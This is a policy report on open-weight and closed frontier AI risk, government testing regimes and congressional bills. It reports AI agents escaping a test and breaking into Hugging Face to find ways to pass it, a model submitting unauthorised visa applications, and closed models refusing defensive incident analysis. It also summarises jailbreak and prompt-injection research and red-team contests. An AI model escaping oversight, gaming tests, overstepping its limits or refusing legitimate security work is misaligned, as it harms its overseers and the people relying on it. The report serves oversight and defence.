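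Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81 per cent is reassuring depends on which model it is compared with. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so by that comparison Kimi K3.1 Pro added nothing to what attackers could already download. But it scored far higher than Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, which had scored 33.3 per cent. A series of releases can therefore raise the total risk a great deal even if each adds little beyond a competitor's latest model, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

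Removing training data may work better in biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of small models. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much effort to restore the knowledge as earlier protections had, and caused no measurable loss of ability in other subjects. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, so filtering can't protect against a user who already has a good source. Hacking is probably harder to filter because much of it is ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

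Safeguards that rely on a model refusing requests are much weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused when asked to build an attack step by step without a stated bad purpose. Zhipu released its successor, GLM-5.3, to trusted partners first, in August, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), and its weights were public by the following month. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI's results for the earlier model are consistent with theirs. People who run open weights themselves can also remove such safeguards altogether.

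### A laboratory trial in biology

The lag estimates for cyber capability can't be applied to biology, where tests mostly measure what a model writes rather than what a person can do with it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

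This design measures marginal risk directly, since the control group shows what people can do with existing tools. The results are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. They are weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

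The models in the trial are also far out of date. By CAISI's overall measure, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download something stronger than what the novices used. The trial did not include trained biologists, who might gain more from a model because they already have the practical skills. A trial like this takes months, and developers release new models every few weeks, so regulators will usually have to decide about a model before anyone has tested it this way.

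### What defenders gain

Open weights make models easier to examine. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Zhipu's cooperation. It checked its set-up by reproducing some of Zhipu's published scores. When the two governments tested Kimi K3, its weights were not yet public, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. This made their estimate of its overall cyber capability less certain than those for other models.

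Defenders can also use the models to find flaws in software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. The company rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities medium or high severity. But Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders using the closed Mythos Preview had already found more than 10,000. Open weights let people without privileged access do the same work, including people who want to exploit flaws instead of reporting them.

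The best-known case of an open model helping a defender is from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. News reports said that the company turned to a Chinese model after failing to get help from American ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) broadly confirms this. Staff at the company first tried to use commercial closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

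Hugging Face says its existing monitoring system, which also uses AI, detected the breach, and it mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), however, reports that the company used GLM-5.2 both to detect the breach and to respond to it. The company's first disclosure did not name the closed models. Fortune (2026) reported that a later one named Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

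According to an earlier Fortune report (2026), David Sacks argued that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models will do. Hugging Face, however, wrote that the incident was no argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

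The company estimated that AI did in hours what would usually take days. This time saving came from having a model that would do the work, and a closed model might have provided it too if Anthropic had been able to verify who was asking. Open weights were the solution available at the time. Hugging Face makes money from open models, so it has an interest in the story, but it had little reason to invent an embarrassing break-in.

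The incident also doesn't show that open models help attackers, because the intruders were OpenAI's own models. These models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped from a test and were looking for information that would help them pass it. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. One successful defence isn't enough evidence to show who is right.

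### The House chairs' investigation

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China select committee published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had spent seven months on it and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

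The chairs compare the models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying it after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because someone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. But the comparison probably overstates how hard a model would be to remove, because carriers had to replace physical equipment across their networks, while the chairs estimate that replacing a model can take months.

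The House Homeland Security Committee cites break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that a criminal has used an open model in a serious attack, but to estimate how much risk the model added, investigators would also need to know whether the attacker could have succeeded with other tools.

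The chairs also write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The tests broadly support this claim, although six months is still within the range of estimates. The chairs' warning about hidden differences in how Chinese models behave is harder to check. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by inserting malicious instructions into the emails and documents it reads. No publicly known attack succeeded, and the model resisted new attacks better than other open models but less well than closed American ones.

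The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, testing them systematically, requiring a list of the AI models inside a product, and building American open-weight alternatives. The investigation also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs have separately urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

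None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, welcomed the report and told her that companies will ignore security to save money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution commented on the investigation in July, before it ended. He told CNBC, in remarks that Slashdot reproduces, that he thought the government could restrict what its agencies and contractors use, but that banning Chinese open models altogether was "ultimately impossible".

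The recommendations are closer to Chan's view than to a general ban. They allow for American firms' need for cheap models they can adapt, so they help small firms more than a ban. A list of the models inside each product would give officials information they lack, but a small software company might struggle to compile one if its suppliers won't disclose what they use.

### What a lag of several months is worth

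AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April for this reason. Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities.

The length of the lag can greatly affect how many users are still exposed when an open model catches up. Suppose a closed model reveals a flaw, the software's maker publishes a repair two months later, and half of the remaining users install it every two months after that. If an equally capable open model arrives after four months, half of users are still exposed. If it arrives after seven months, about 18 per cent are. Publishing the repair two months sooner helps as much as lengthening the lag by two months. If the maker published it immediately,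 the exposed share after four months would fall to 25 per cent.

A lag of months helps much less when the defence takes years to develop, as with a new vaccine. A government can't rely on the lag against such threats, so it has a stronger reason to require tests before anyone publishes a model's weights.

Governments can also use the lag to forecast what open models will be able to do. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, which has stronger security and no planted way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed on the same network. GPT-6 Astra was available by October, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open model would be able to break in during the first half of 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models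 in 2027.

Such forecasts can be wrong. In July, AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match closed models' unusually large jumps that spring. By December, an open model had matched a closed model released after those jumps. Open models' lag might still grow if Chinese developers run short of chips, or shrink if they get better at distillation.

A government can't turn the lag into permanent containment by restricting its own developers, because the leading open models come from China. Even an international agreement to withhold new weights would leave the existing ones in circulation.

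## How governments have gathered information on frontier models

Officials can download and test an open model at any time. To examine a closed model before release, or to learn that a company is training one, they need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand answers. The US government has tried both since 2023, while California and the EU have relied mainly on legal requirements.

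### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government question companies about industries that matter to national defence. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its measures to protect the weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

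For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³ operations. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, such a training run costs about $140,000, so this part of the order could have applied to a university laboratory. The order required companies to report their test results but not to run any particular test.

The department ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The rule would have required companies to report each quarter any qualifying training run or cluster they planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes his approach as a sharp departure that put winning the AI race with China ahead of governing risk.

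The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the department learned anything new from the pilot survey. The department forecast that the permanent rule would take 5,000 hours a year, which would have been a small burden in return for early notice of training runs. Officials would have heard about a run months before there was a model to test, and could have arranged staff and secure computers in time.

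The compute threshold is now outdated, however. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that Anthropic therefore wants rules to start at 10²⁵. The 2023 duty would have missed most of these models, although the reports on computing clusters might still have alerted the department to their training. The three state laws also use 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover training runs that cost about $14 million, so legislators would need a second test, such as revenue or total spending, to avoid burdening small developers.

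### Monitoring open models after the NTIA report

The same executive order asked the NTIA to study open-weight models. The agency's July 2024 report advised the government to collect evidence on their risks and benefits, judge that evidence against thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them, for example by restricting access to its weights.

The US government appears never to have built this system as the NTIA described it. The closest equivalent is the series of tests that CAISI has published since September 2025, beginning with DeepSeek's models. These tests have tracked how far open Chinese models trail closed American ones, which is a large part of what the NTIA wanted to know. Officials can learn much less from them about what people do with a model after downloading it.

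The government has not published any thresholds for taking action. Kimi K3.1 Pro recently matched a leading closed model at breaking into simulated networks, but no public document explains what result would have led the government to do more than write a report. Without thresholds, developers can't predict when a restriction might come, and officials can more easily put off an awkward decision.

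The tests cost open developers almost nothing, because CAISI downloads the weights and pays for the computing. No other method of gathering information places so little burden on small developers. But the testing depends on a small agency with an uncertain future. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* noted that CAISI's head resigned in July 2026. Only Congress can give the agency a lasting mandate and budget.

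### Testing agreements with closed laboratories

CAISI can't download closed models, so it has relied on agreements. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither company had a legal duty to sign.

The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker could have combined them with a method of hijacking the model to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

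OpenAI gained as much from this as the government did, since it got expert security work for little more than its engineers' time. Companies have good reason to welcome findings they can fix in a day, but less reason to welcome one that would delay a launch by months. The agreements gave officials no power to insist on a delay. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim complained in April 2026 that the public was at the mercy of "a private company grading its own homework", because each laboratory still decided for itself what to release.

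### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a different kind of voluntary review. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
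2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen their own security.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than a month. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, advise developers to allow for the extra time.

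The classified tests measure only hacking ability, so the government will not learn from them whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also gives the lead to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, is only one of the bodies that the others must consult.

Classification makes the process harder for newcomers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that they had no chance to comment on the criteria. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider which staff will need security clearances. Large laboratories with military contracts already employ people with clearances, but a small one would have to find them or wait for its own staff to be vetted.

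The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. It also requires terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks, but leaves the details for later.

By September the White House had not published the August framework. The order also requires no public report on the results of the reviews, so outsiders cannot judge whether they have found anything or changed any release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. If this is right, developers already treat the government's agreement as necessary, despite the order's disclaimer.

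This is a newsletter's brief judgement, but it fits earlier events. Before the order existed, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. That spring, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that the government was already "sort of" regulating the deployment of models.

### The Fable 5 order

The disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under that part of the order, and the government has other powers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration issued an export-control directive against Anthropic following the dispute over a security flaw. Anthropic responded by shutting down Fable 5 and its Mythos model worldwide, so American customers lost access too. The administration reversed the directive on 30 June.

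Officials acted before their review process existed; the order gave the agencies until 1 August to design it. They had no agreed test for whether a model was too dangerous to leave in use and no agreed period for examining one. Examining the model earlier might have settled the dispute before any customer depended on it.

The reversal doesn't prove that the government overreacted. Eighteen days could have been long enough for Anthropic to fix a serious flaw, or for officials to realise that the flaw was minor. Either way, the shutdown was expensive. A company that earned $10 billion a year from the two models would lose nearly $500 million in 18 days if its customers paid nothing, and some customers would switch permanently to a competitor.

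Anthropic could at least obey the directive fully and restore the service when it ended. For an open-weight developer, a directive issued before publication would in effect ban release while it lasted. If the directive came after publication, the developer could not fully comply, because it could shut down only its own paid service.

American export rules generally don't cover information that its owner has already published. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of the most advanced closed model weights, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Officials who wanted to use export controls against an open model would therefore need to act before its release, when they know least about it.

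The consequences of acting on weak evidence therefore differ between closed and open models. Suppose officials issue five such orders and only one of the models is dangerous. If all five are closed, the orders contain the dangerous model but take the four harmless ones offline for 18 days each, a total of 72 days of lost service. If all five are open and already published, the developers of the four harmless models still lose their paid services, but every downloaded copy of the dangerous model stays in use.

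The American framework's exemption therefore spares developers of open models the review and its delay, but it also means that officials who become alarmed just before a release will have no test results to reassure them and may resort to a cruder power. An open developer could reduce this risk with a staged release, like Zhipu's for GLM-5.3.

### What California and the EU have learned

State and European laws require companies to report, so governments should get information even from companies that would rather not share it. Very little of it has reached the public so far. California has required incident reports since January 2026, but they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The office must publish its first anonymised yearly summary in January 2027. Until then, outsiders won't know how many incidents developers have reported.

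Safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, and people have begun to use them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's framework with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was unclear.

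The Midas Project could make this complaint only because the company had published a plan. But developers write their own frameworks, and vague commitments are hard to violate. Unless the state sets minimum standards for precision, a company that fears such complaints can make its next framework vaguer without penalty.

In Europe, developers that signed the code of practice send their frameworks and detailed reports on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries only where doing so would help reduce a systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code and must satisfy the Commission another way. The AI Office may have learned a good deal from the answers to its first requests for information, but small developers hoping to learn from other companies' mistakes have gained little.

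Campaigners think legislators have not learned enough from these laws either. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what frontier models can do (ARI, 2026). California's law had been in force for more than eight months by then. The signatories want stricter rules, so they have an interest in describing the current ones as inadequate. Still, a reporting system that sends nearly everything to one office in confidence can do little to inform the legislators who write the next law.

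### Rogue behaviour and hired auditors

The letter followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents, and the White House responded with promises from companies instead of a law. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

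A group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the commitment. Its first action came in October, after an Anthropic model still in testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The group told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. It warned it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

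Visa applications go to the government, so officials received this model's mistake directly. They would probably not hear about an incident inside a company's network unless the company told them. The Super Intelligence Force therefore plans a reporting system to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group met formally on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February to decide how the government should handle the technology. The group also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

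At a meeting in early December, the six companies agreed to deadlines for the promises they made in September. By 31 December, each must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January, by which date the companies also aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

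A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. What the government learns will depend partly on whether the auditor can see unreleased models, whether it reports to officials or only to its client, and whether the client can edit the report. Illinois has settled some of these questions by law for its own audits, which will not start until 2028.

There may also be too few auditors. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) finds that not enough people have the skills to staff auditing organisations at the level the strongest proposals require. Irwin mentions a Massachusetts bill that would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies. Six of the richest firms in the world are about to hire from this small group. If Illinois later requires an audit of an open-weight laboratory with $600 million in revenue, the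 laboratory may find that the best auditors are already busy and that the others charge high fees. A shortage of auditors could therefore favour incumbents even if the rules treat all firms alike.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these promises with legal duties. In September, Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan reported. It would also let the government block some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

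Three other proposals were under discussion in early December. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues find the same basic structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

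| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | An evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Official approval | Tests against standards set by the government, which also apply before internal use |
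| Distinctive feature | Least prescriptive of the three | A full licensing system | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, shows how a federal law might treat developers of different sizes. It sorts them by both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier in the July text | Conditions | Main duties |
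|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI | Safety framework, yearly audit, reports on catastrophic risk |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI | Assessment by a verification organisation |

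The spending test would help some mid-sized firms. A laboratory with annual revenue of $600 million that spent $300 million a year on AI would have spent $900 million over three years, just below the limit for the large tier. California, New York and Illinois would all count it as large. But because a developer must meet both the revenue and spending conditions to enter the large tier, one that gave its models away and had almost no revenue would keep the light duties even if it spent billions. This would be generous to open developers, but a very capable model could be released with little scrutiny.

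The July text does not exempt open models. It gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had offered a model as a closed service would therefore need to publish a new transparency report before or when it released the weights, a step that nobody can reverse. The fine could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Fines at that rate would ruin a small laboratory much faster than the fixed maximum in New York.

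The regulator could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If leading models continue to need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them again. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July text for barely creating the office that would have to write definitions, license the verification organisations, review the thresholds and read confidential incident reports. Many of the office's rules would be due within 180 days.

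Under the July text, organisations that examine models need a licence, but developers do not. A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives the organisation a strong reason to be careful, but it would suffer much less for delaying a safe model, so its reviews might become slow. In the July version, only the very largest developers would face that delay.

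A licence like the one the MONITOR Act proposes would probably be harder on open developers than on closed ones. Officials can reverse their approval of a closed model later, so they would want more proof before letting anyone publish weights, which cannot be recalled. A small laboratory might run out of money while gathering that proof. Much would depend on which models needed a licence. If the law covered only models well ahead of those already available to download, few small developers would need one.

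The SAFE AI Act draft would use government staff as auditors, so developers would not have to pay private ones. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. For open developers, the most important question is whether this liability would cover copies modified by someone else. A closed laboratory can withdraw a model after the first lawsuit, but an open one could face claims for as long as people ran its model's weights.

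The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. Such limits could protect or weaken incumbents, depending on how CAISI set them. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on some scale, a challenger's model scores 80, and no company may improve its model by more than 10 per cent a year. After three years of maximum growth, the scores would be about 133 and 106, and the gap would have widened from 20 points to about 27. If the limit applied only to models that scored above 100, it would not slow the challenger until its model passed that score.

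Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but see the 18-month delay before most of its measures take effect as its main weakness. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost at once. For those 18 months, the government could therefore stop a model without yet having the evaluators to judge whether it should, which is close to its position in the Fable 5 dispute.

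The SAFE AI Act is also the only one with a formal sponsor from each party. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

### Secrets, favours and promises that harden

Governments that collect sensitive information can lose it. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software flaws they have found, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker. In January 2024, intruders got into a system at CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps run the clearinghouse. The system held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses, although CISA found no evidence that the intruders copied anything.

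Ropes & Gray also warns that someone suing a company might later obtain what the company had told the clearinghouse. The order provides for the protection of confidential material, but by its own terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer would need a separate agreement with the government. A criminal statute forbids federal officials to reveal trade secrets, but punishing an official would not restore the value of a secret already revealed.

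Officials can avoid much of this danger by collecting less. They need to run a model to measure how well it hacks, but they can often do this on the developer's machines without holding the weights. They rarely need to know how the developer trained it. An open developer risks less than a closed one by handing over weights, since it plans to publish them anyway, but it may want to keep some of its training data or methods private.

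A second danger is that firms already in contact with officials get better treatment. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal security resources or become trusted partners. The six companies that signed the September commitment agreed its deadlines directly with the officials in charge. This gave them a chance to argue for dates and definitions that suited them, which small developers who may one day face the same expectations did not have.

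These meetings can have this effect without any corruption, because officials who want to learn about frontier models quickly will naturally talk to the companies that make most of them. The government could offset the advantage by publishing minutes and draft standards, accepting written comments, and choosing trusted partners through an open application process. The NSA could also publish a rough, unclassified description of the abilities that make a model count as covered, without revealing the test questions.

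The last danger is that a voluntary scheme gradually becomes compulsory. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers join the framework, others will face informal pressure to join, and that joining may become the standard for judging whether a developer was careful. Insurers and large customers could then require it of firms that the order never mentions. The language of the Super Intelligence Force adds to this pressure, since a company that needs federal contracts won't ignore a warning from the director of national intelligence, even though no statute backs it.

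Some movement in this direction may be justified, because under a purely voluntary scheme the government learns least about the companies with the most to hide. But a small developer is worse off under an informal demand than under a clear law that is equally strict. A law can set a size threshold, a deadline and a maximum fine, and a developer below the threshold knows it is exempt. Under an informal scheme, the developer has to guess what officials expect, which is easier for firms with offices in Washington. If officials quietly ask a company to delay a release, it may also have no formal decision to appeal, whereas the bill that senators discussed in September would have let it go to court.

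## What developer communities can tell regulators

The officials who agreed deadlines with six large AI companies heard mainly from people who build leading models. Howard wanted governments to also consult the many others who learn about these models by adapting them, attacking them or building products on them. These outsiders notice failures that a laboratory's own tests missed, and they can tell when a proposed rule makes no sense for the way open projects work.

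### Failures that laboratories miss

AI laboratories test their models for the uses they expect. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and acknowledged that it had not tested for flattery before release. It also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, which made the fault more serious.

A laboratory that tests a new model only in English could miss failures in other languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach used a public translation service to translate 520 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried each request in several of these languages could get GPT-4, which is now obsolete, to comply with 79 per cent of the requests, compared with about 1 per cent in English.

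Outsiders can also compare models from companies that don't share their test results. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for strings of characters that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. They worked on up to 88 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 54 per cent to GPT-4, but only 2 per cent to Claude 2. Any of the companies could have found that its own model was vulnerable, but only a comparison could show that several shared the weakness and one had largely avoided it. The researchers needed open weights to find the strings, so open release helped expose a flaw in closed products, though attackers could have used the same method.

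### Public tests, bounties and shared tools

Governments have supported several events at which large numbers of people attack AI models. At one, held with White House backing at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, each participant had 50 minutes to make a model misbehave, for example by revealing a hidden credit card number. *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (Storchan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that many successful prompts looked like ordinary requests, such as asking for a story. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a challenge on Asian languages and cultures in late 2024. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan held in spring 2025, with support from UK AISI, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their instructions.

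Companies also pay bounties to people who find flaws. Anthropic offered money for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. It first invited selected testers and later opened the challenge to everyone.

| Event | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 people, eight models | 15.5% of about 17,000 conversations succeeded |
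| Singapore, 2024 | 54 people from nine countries, plus over 300 online | About two-thirds of successes at the in-person event were in regional languages |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 people, 22 agents | Over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded |
| Anthropic, invited testers, 2024 | 183 people | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic, open to all, 2025 | 339 people | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

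These numbers don't measure how unsafe each model was. The DEF CON organisers counted conversations and Gray Swan counted single attacks, so their success rates of 15.5 per cent and about 3 per cent aren't comparable. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge found a way to beat the system that the invited testers had missed, but between the two tests the company had changed the system to refuse fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to beat.

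The agent contest produced the most useful finding for regulators. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attack attempts, and the larger or more capable ones were not reliably harder to attack. A compute threshold is therefore a poor guide to which agents a criminal could hijack. The organisers also turned the strongest attacks into a standard test and ran it on 19 models, so the work remained useful after the contest. The DEF CON report came out eight months after the event, by which time companies had replaced some of the models.

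Open developers can also run events to find flaws in their models. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that participants earned money by showing that the model's documentation needed correcting. This suits open weights, because a developer who can't fix every copy of a model can still correct its documentation.

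Bug bounties mostly reveal the kinds of flaws that a company chooses to pay for. OpenAI's programme, launched in 2023, originally offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Incident databases are not restricted in this way. One of them, the AI Incident Database, is maintained by volunteers and researchers and collects reports of harm from the press and the public. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. Some of that rise may reflect more AI use or more press attention, and the database may miss failures that no journalist covers.

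Shared software lets officials check outsiders' results themselves. In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free tool for writing and running model tests, and outside developers have since contributed many of the more than 100 tests in a companion collection. When a volunteer reports a flaw and includes an Inspect test, an official can run the test on the same model and on its competitors. Small developers can also use the shared tests instead of paying to design their own, which reduces one of the fixed costs of compliance.

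### Legal protection and standard flaw reports

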